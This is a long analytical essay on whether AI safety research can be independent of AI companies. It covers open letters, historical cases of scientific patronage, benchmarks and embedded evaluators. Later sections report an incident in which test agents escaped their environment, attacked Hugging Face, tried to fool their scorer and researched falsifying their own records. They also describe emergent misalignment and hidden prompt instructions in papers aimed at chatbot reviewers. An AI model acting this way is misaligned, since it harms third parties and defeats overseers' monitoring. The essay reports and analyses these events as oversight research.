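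Eleven of the 13 signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism and not to punish staff who go public after internal channels fail. Few people outside the field had heard of them, but the well-known scientists Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter, lending their standing to people with inside knowledge. California's 2025 law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to it, since OpenAI's exit agreements had already caused a scandal.

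AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories to the superintelligence statement, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The number later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety. Most signatories had no scientific authority, but they showed politicians that the concern crossed party lines, which may have been more useful. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin), also cited a poll in which Americans opposed superintelligence. The poll predated the statement's release, so it can't show that the statement persuaded anyone.

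The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety. This condition would give scientists a veto, but it does not specify which scientists count. Company researchers and their critics could both claim to speak for the consensus.

### Pacing the Frontier

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day worked at frontier AI companies. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then advance faster than people's ability to control the results. They wanted the US government to support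 an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of signatures by company. It found 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are rough, because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. They also say little about the most senior people, who signed much more often. Amodei signed, and so did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at DeepMind.

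Unlike the celebrities who had signed the year before, these signatories had highly relevant knowledge, but none was independent of the industry. People who use AI to build AI every day are well placed to say how much of the work AI already does, but they have no special knowledge of whether the United States and China could verify an agreement.

According to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), about a quarter of the first signatories (267) were anonymous. Anonymous signatures can show how widespread a worry is, but they lend no scientific standing, because readers can't tell whether colleagues respect the signatories.

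The large number of signatures also depended on cautious wording. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean fixing models that break into other companies or preventing machines from replacing humanity. He suspected that readers would think of the first and many signatories of the second. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was acceptable in exchange for so many important names. He was probably right if the aim was to get officials' attention, but officials cannot learn from the letter how dangerous these scientists think AI is.

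OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Recent events may have helped it more than the signatories' reputations did. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the world might have to slow AI development so that society could prepare.

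Fowler (2020), in *Pierre Bourdieu on social transformation*, explains that Bourdieu saw the Dreyfus affair as a crisis that spread through the army, the law and literature until their separate conflicts coincided. He would have expected the security failure of July 2026 to matter because it similarly became a problem for researchers, managers and politicians at once. Without that crisis, the same letter might have had little effect.

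In September, Hinton and Bengio wrote a paper on the pace of AI development with Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. Such a paper can combine the professors' independence with the company scientists' inside knowledge, and unlike a signature, it gives critics arguments to examine. But readers may extend their trust in Hinton to claims that only the companies can check. Marking which claims rest on unpublished company data could reduce this risk.

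### Whether company heads sign out of self-interest

Critics suspect that executives sign warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, or to obtain rules that burden their rivals. The executives' choices of what to sign give this suspicion some support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. None signed the pause letter or the call to prohibit superintelligence, either of which would have stopped their most important work. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to prepare for a slowdown but did not require one.

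However, an executive who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might behave the same way. Suppose two companies would each get 3 points if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. Both would prefer a government that could make them slow down, because each would then get 3. Axios uses this model, the prisoner's dilemma, to describe the companies' position after the July letter.

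Self-interest could still affect which rules an executive asks for. Willison (2026) mentions another letter from that summer, which defended models whose weights anyone can download and which Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said the company had never advocated banning such models, but he called for a crackdown on rivals who train their models on other models' outputs. That policy might prevent misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales. Company heads are therefore more credible when they warn of a danger than when they say whom the government should restrain.

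Ordinary employees sometimes oppose their employers' interests. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take on an arrangement Anthropic had refused (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Signing the letter was better evidence of independence than signing "Pacing the Frontier", which the largest employers supported.

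### Whether a prize makes someone a good forecaster

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for work on neural networks he had done decades earlier. The prize shows that he made an important discovery, not that he can predict what AI will do. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

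Prizes can't settle the dispute, because prize-winners disagree. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

Expertise in AI seems to help somewhat with forecasts about AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting other events, about AI progress. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups were far too cautious, but the experts were less so. The median expert also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Nobody knows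 whether being better at forecasting AI progress makes someone better at forecasting extinction.

A prize also lends less authority as its winner moves away from his subject. Fortune (2026) describes how Hinton's warnings have widened since 2023 from misuse and loss of control to include mass unemployment, which he blames on capitalism. He may be right, but he knows much more about how neural networks learn than about labour markets. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed a warning about AI's economic effects, according to CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026). This group is closer to the collective Bourdieu wanted, since the economists could supply the expertise in labour markets that Hinton lacks.

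### Resignation

A scientist who resigns in protest also gains a political voice, and her warning is more credible if she gives something up by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, then little known, expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024. He helped organise "Right to Warn" and then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it.

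Bourdieu's model fits this case imperfectly. Zola had earned his fame as a novelist before he used it in politics, whereas Kokotajlo's authority came largely from having worked at OpenAI and from what he gave up by leaving. Such authority doesn't last long, because a former employee's knowledge of a company soon goes out of date. To keep an audience, he had to produce new work that people found worth reading.

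Researchers can leave a lab more easily if a rival is hiring. Jan Leike soon had a new team at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic could benefit from his criticism of OpenAI, though this doesn't make the criticism wrong.

Senior scientists can lend their standing to someone who resigns. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes the support he received, including from Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon.

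Christiano's statement carried weight partly because he had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. The public learns more when a scientist known for optimism becomes alarmed than when a pessimist repeats a warning. But Christiano announced at the same time that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit. The move may help him reduce the danger, though it also makes him less independent of the company's fortunes.

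### Whether expert warnings change opinions

The best experiments on expert statements concern climate change. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues studied 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and a control group did not. The message substantially corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree, by 0.47 standard deviations, but it changed their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.1 or less and did not directly increase their support for public action.

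A letter about AI might change opinions even less, because AI scientists agree less than climate scientists do, but people have also had less time to form fixed opinions about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about such risks, and no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public. However, the experiments tested headlines, not scientists' signatures, and measured opinions soon after participants read them.

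### What speaking out costs

Scientists who enter politics may lose the public's trust. Floyd Zhang tested this with about 4,000 Americans in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), telling some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

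Scientists risk less credibility by taking a position on policy than by endorsing a candidate. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he called for limits on carbon emissions. People seem to judge the particular demand rather than advocacy in general. AI scientists therefore probably risk little by warning of a danger, but could lose more credibility if one party adopts the policy they propose and the other attacks it.

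Colleagues may be harsher than the public on scientists who speak out. In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences refused to admit the astronomer Carl Sagan, and many people blamed his television fame. But a 2008 study by Pablo Jensen and colleagues found that researchers at the CNRS, France's national research centre, who spoke to the public were more active academically than the rest. Speaking out evidently had not ruined their careers, though it may not have helped them either, since journalists and schools tend to invite scientists who are already successful.

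Speaking out is riskiest for people with little scientific standing. Hinton was 75 and already famous when he began issuing warnings about AI. A postdoctoral researcher who signs the same letter as Hinton adds almost nothing to its authority, and someone who disagrees with the letter may review her next job application.

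## Earlier sciences that depended on a few patrons

A junior researcher can risk annoying one reviewer if there are plenty of other places to apply. AI safety offers few, but other sciences have been in the same position. Some of them still judged work largely by their own standards rather than their patrons' wishes, so relying on a few patrons does not rule out independence.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

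Before the Second World War, private foundations were the main patrons of academic science in the United States. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put the physicist Warren Weaver in charge of its natural sciences division. Weaver wanted biologists to use the methods of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he called the result "molecular biology".

Robert Kohler describes in *The Management of Science* (1976) how this gave the foundation's officers new power. In the 1920s the foundation had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments and let them decide how to use it. Weaver instead chose individual projects that fitted his plan, and by the end of 1934 he had selected 39. A typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, often for a physicist and a biologist to work together. At first he relied on committees of outside scientists, but he increasingly made the choices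 himself.

Some scientists objected at the time. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, warned in 1934 that grants would tempt people into subjects that did not really interest them. He thought some projects had been proposed because they suited the foundation's scheme rather than because they were feasible. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led a review of the foundation's policies, admitted that universities would "develop a zeal" for whatever the foundation announced an interest in. He asked the officers to be careful but left them with more control than before.

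The foundation therefore had considerable influence over which topics scientists studied, but scientists still judged the results themselves. In 1936 Weaver named the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the chemist Linus Pauling among the best evidence that his programme was working. Wrinch had proposed that proteins are closed cages of linked rings. In 1939 Pauling and Carl Niemann published a severe attack on her theory, and chemists largely abandoned it. The Rockefeller Foundation funded both Wrinch and Pauling but had no commercial interest in the structure of proteins, and its funding evidently did not protect Wrinch from Pauling's criticism.

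Historians disagree about how much Weaver's money achieved. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am argued that historians had greatly overrated it. According to García Deister's summary in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am held that the foundation paid to transfer instruments and techniques from physics to biology, which she called a colonisation. In her view, this made biology more molecular but did not create the discipline of molecular biology that emerged in the 1960s.

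Four historians, Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst, each published a reply. Yoxen argued that the foundation had organised research around problems it considered fundamental, and that it wanted to change what counted as an explanation in biology. Fuerst thought physics had given the new discipline its problems as well as its tools. Abir-Am answered that they had mistaken the officers' philosophy for their policy, because the officers had mainly paid for the transfer of techniques.

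If Yoxen is right, the foundation influenced the standards of recognition, which is more serious than choosing topics. Kohler provides some support for this, reporting that the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent from Weaver's list of grantees and that a new generation trained in Weaver's favoured techniques emerged in the late 1930s.

García Deister offers a counterexample. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how bacteria switch a group of genes on and off. Historians often say this solved the kind of fundamental problem the foundation had identified in advance. But the two men had been studying different things on different floors, and formulated the problem only after noticing that their results were analogous. The foundation had helped supply equipment. Her example is persuasive for Paris in the 1950s, when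 governments were already paying for much of biology, but less so for America in the 1930s, when biologists had few other sources of funding.

After the war, public agencies became the main patrons of American science. Kohler notes that the agencies' size and use of peer review left managers like Weaver less discretion.

### The tobacco companies' research council

In January 1954, after reports that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice, American cigarette companies announced that they would fund research into smoking and health. The body they set up became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. It promised grantees "complete scientific freedom in conducting their research" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*).

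On paper, the council had a respectable system of peer review. Harmon McAllister, its scientific director in the 1990s, described it in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his testimony for the tobacco companies when the government sued them in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. A board of scientists rated the applications, and he used its advice to decide which to fund. He had never worked for a tobacco company, though the companies funded the council.

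But the council also had projects that the board did not choose. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) reported, based on internal company documents, that the companies' lawyers had made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations in the 1970s and 1980s, favouring scientists whose research might help defend the industry in court. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that the lawyers recommended projects and the companies approved them.

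SourceWatch, which is openly hostile to the industry, argues that the council had no need to interfere with ordinary grants because it picked friendly scientists. A survey of the council's grantees by Michael Cummings and colleagues, published in 1991, suggests a different explanation. Nearly all respondents believed that smoking causes serious disease, but only about one in six said their council project examined the health effects of smoking. The board may have honestly chosen good biology projects, and the companies could then advertise how much research they supported even though most of it did not examine those effects.

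Some of the council's research dealt more directly with smoking. In the 1970s, Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to smoke under a contract with the council and found cancers of the larynx. By his account, the council's representatives pressed him not to call them cancer and warned that he would lose his funding if he did. He published a softened version but still lost the funding.

Reform came from outside the council's board. Researchers who did not need the companies' money had established the danger of smoking, beginning with studies in 1950. One of these was by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who worked with Britain's Medical Research Council. The companies agreed in a 1998 legal settlement to disband their own council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

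A board of good scientists is therefore weak evidence of independence if the patron keeps a second budget outside the board's control. Anyone who compares technology companies with tobacco companies, as Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla did, should look for such a budget.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Pharmaceutical companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for the medical research network Cochrane, reviewed the evidence on whether this affects the results. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

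Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other trials were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored trials were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their results (risk ratio 0.83). These ratios do not measure how much sponsorship exaggerated a drug's benefit, and Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 papers on the size of the effect were too different to combine.

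Companies' skill at choosing drugs that work can't fully explain why sponsored trials favor the sponsor's drug, because companies also test their drugs against each other's. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed such comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored studies. When olanzapine was compared with risperidone, the results favored the drug whose maker had paid for the study.

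Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks for bias, such as whether a trial hid from patients which treatment they got, do not explain why industry-funded trials tend to favor the sponsor's product. A sponsor can pass all these checks and still choose a weak dose of the rival drug. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence the outcome, including how it frames the question and which results it reports.

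Unwelcome results often went unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which covered all 74 trials. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the agency considered 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

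Turner could discover this because the companies had to give the agency their data before they could sell the drugs. Trial registration gave other researchers a similar, though weaker, check. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law required sponsors to register many trials and report their results.

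Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or to change its main measure of success after seeing the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. The drop may also be partly because better ordinary care left new treatments less room to help. The trials had public funding, so registration probably limited the influence of researchers' own wish for a positive result as well as any sponsor's.

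Registration works only if someone compares the register with the article. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) did so for 147 properly registered trials and found discrepancies in 46. Openness about methods has not removed the sponsor's advantage either. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding. Among all these trials, results were favourable about as often whether or not the full protocol was available. Highly cited trials are more likely than most to report successes, so these percentages are too high for drug trials in general.

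### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, American vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed research on the health effects of exhaust fumes, but neither trusted studies the other had paid for. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute and agreed to split its core budget equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

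Neither the agency nor the companies can appoint the institute's board alone. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and writes a commentary. The institute publishes both, whatever the findings, and does not recommend policies.

Its best-known test concerned research it had not funded. In the Harvard Six Cities study (1993), Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). The EPA relied partly on this study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality.

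Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead. The institute selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the records and tried many other statistical models, and in 2000 it reported an increase of 28%, almost the same as the original figure. For a larger study by the American Cancer Society, it found 18% where the original researchers had found 17%. A new finding was that the association was weaker among better-educated people.

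The result suited the EPA but was awkward for the vehicle makers, and more so for owners of coal-fired power stations, which also produce fine particles. Two years later the EPA was disappointed in turn, when researchers funded by the institute at Johns Hopkins University discovered that settings in their statistical software had inflated an estimate of how many more people die on polluted days. The estimated increase in deaths fell from 0.41% to 0.27% for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. The institute published the corrections in 2003, and both sponsors continued to support it.

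### Conditions that separate the cases

| Case | Patrons' interest in the results | Who chose the judges | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | little in any particular finding | the foundation for grants; journals and rival scientists for results | up to the researchers |
| Tobacco council | strong and shared by all the companies | the companies or their lawyers | promised, but disputed for some contract work |
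| Drug trials | strong, usually one company per trial | the company for investigators; regulators and journals separately | partly compulsory since 2007 |
| Health Effects Institute | strong but opposed | a board that neither side appoints alone | compulsory |

Whether the patrons wanted the same findings explains the differences better than how many patrons there were. The tobacco council's patrons were commercial rivals, but they all wanted doubt about whether cigarettes kill, so a director who pleased one company on this subject pleased the rest. At the Health Effects Institute, a director who softened a result to please the vehicle makers would have risked losing the half of the budget that came from the EPA.

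A protected board and a duty to publish matter most when research findings could hurt the patron. The Rockefeller Foundation's grantees refuted each other freely without either safeguard, but tobacco research needed both. Drug trials became more reliable partly because outsiders could demand results that companies preferred to withhold. But a duty to publish is not enough by itself, because a sponsor who designs a trial can often make a favorable result more likely.

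Four histories can't prove that these conditions cause independence. The Health Effects Institute may also have succeeded because both sponsors badly needed research that the other would accept. If a government stopped caring about air pollution, or the companies stopped fearing regulation, that sponsor could leave.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

In these histories, patrons seldom controlled the things scientists studied as completely as an AI company controls a closed model. Nobody owned proteins. Researchers could buy cigarettes in a shop and ask smokers about their health, so the tobacco companies could corrupt their own council without stopping anyone else's work. Harvard held the Six Cities data and could give them to the institute without a vehicle maker's permission.

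An experimental drug is the closest parallel to an AI model, because its manufacturer controls the supply. But the manufacturer can't sell the drug until a regulator has seen the evidence. Most governments can't hold back an AI model in this way, and even a board with perfectly balanced funding could not test a model that its developer refused to share.

The difference gets worse over time. Krewski's team could reanalyse data that Harvard had begun collecting in the 1970s. If an AI company withdraws a model after a year, nobody outside the company can repeat an old experiment on it, even if the original researchers published everything they had. Models with openly available weights are the exception, since researchers can keep their own copies.

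## Ways of judging AI safety work that funders do not control

A sceptic could turn the problem of closed models into a general argument:

1. Judging safety work requires access to the models.
2. Companies own the models and decide who gets access.
3. Whoever grants access can influence the judgment.
4. Therefore researchers cannot form standards that companies do not control.

More donor money would not answer this argument. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The argument's premises are very general, though, and do not apply to some ways of judging research.

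### Peer review without access

At a machine learning conference, several reviewers read each paper, usually without knowing who wrote it, and a more senior researcher decides whether to accept it. The conference doesn't pay the reviewers, so in effect their employers, including AI companies, pay for their time. A reviewer who has never used the model being tested can still notice that an experiment lacks a control, but she can't tell whether the company behind the paper ran ten versions of a test and reported the best one.

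Conference review also suffers when reviewers leave the work to chatbots. Transformer reports that ICML has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell chatbots to review them favourably.

The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026. It is meant to provide reviews that are more thorough than a conference's and more formal than votes on the Alignment Forum. An editor recruits reviewers for each paper, and researchers can also nominate themselves. Under one tentative scheme, the journal would pay a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and $100 more for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer also writes a public summary of an accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors who object to the summary can prevent its publication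 by withdrawing the paper.

The journal looks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark." A theorem about how to supervise AI systems would qualify, and no company can stop a rival from checking a proof. The editors also invite refutations of published results. But they normally reject tests of what models can do or tend to do unless the paper also advances theory, so the journal will be most independent of companies on questions where they have little to lose.

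A fund pooled from several donors paid for the journal's first year. One of its senior editors leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI, though advisers don't handle papers. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October, so it has hardly any record yet. Publishing a refutation of work by an editor's employer would be an early sign of independence.

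### Replication on open models

Companies do not control every model worth studying. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a model whose weights anyone can download.

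Other researchers could therefore retrain an open model on similar data and compare it with the original. Within months, one team had produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. OpenAI also investigated the effect in its own models. Nobody needed a company's permission to check the claim, and a university group could afford to do so.

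Replication on open models works best for general claims about how training affects behaviour. An experiment on a small open model can't refute a company's claim that its newest model no longer has a particular fault.

### A standard that rewards ordinary progress

Access does not help much if researchers measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined safety benchmarks, the standard tests that give a model a safety score, and used the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

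They combined many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

Suppose five models have capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and scores of 34, 41, 52, 57 and 66 on a safety benchmark. The correlation is above 0.99, and each 10 points of capability come with about 8 points on the safety benchmark. A company then releases a model with a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 74, and announces that safety has risen by 8 points. The trend predicts a safety score of 74 (66 + 8) for any model that capable, so the company could have got the whole gain by making a better product, without doing any safety research. If it had raised the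 third model's safety score from 52 to 60 while that model's capability stayed at 60, the trend would not explain the gain.

Real correlations were lower than in this example, but often still high. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was roughly 0.8. A donor who rewarded progress on such a benchmark would mostly reward companies for what they already wanted to do, even if every evaluator were honest and independent.

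A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something useful. More capable models may really be more truthful, which would benefit customers. But companies would then probably improve truthfulness anyway, so truthfulness is a poor measure of what safety research adds. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one.

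In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from factual accuracy. It records what a model says when nothing pushes it to lie, then tests whether the model contradicts this under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Companies that announce a safety score need not publish how closely it correlates with capability, but outsiders can often calculate this from public results. *Safetywashing* is evidence against the view that outsiders cannot judge safety work, because its criticism of a widely used standard did not require access to any company's secrets.

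### The outside report on the Hugging Face incident

The sceptic's case is stronger for unreleased models. METR's early work with companies consisted of informal pilots, and METR acknowledged that the companies provided non-public access and computing credits for them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

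A harder case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist investigated and published a joint report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted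 in a draft that their data might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators checked for themselves whether OpenAI had shown them everything. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

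The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Its summaries sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. One did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. METR saw no sign that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, but could not rule it out.

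OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed questions excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. These were probably the subjects on which an outside report could have embarrassed managers most.

The joint report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private draft quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word. OpenAI also commented on the text, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

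METR provides the best evidence that granting access can influence judgment. It wrote that it was aware the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected decisions during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. Readers know about this influence only because METR disclosed it, and they can't tell what the report would have looked like without it.

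The report was still unflattering. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that some had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. It also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, correcting a common account that they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers. In November OpenAI made a new agreement with METR, so METR did not lose its access over one unwelcome report.

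The public knows less about why nobody stopped the agents. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had failed and that it learned of the break-in about a week late, but readers mostly have to take the company's word on this. Once an AI company's models have acted on someone else's computers, though, the company does not control all the evidence. Hugging Face provided a partial check in July by publishing its own account, with code and evidence from its systems.

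### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access, noting that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted to become such an evaluator. But the argument is sound, since the main model in the incident was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

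Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under these conditions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in August.

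Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its managers may not want to upset a partner.

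On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine their developers' control | six people for four months, on agreed claims and models |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | the first assessment covers only that run |
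| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | six weeks |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

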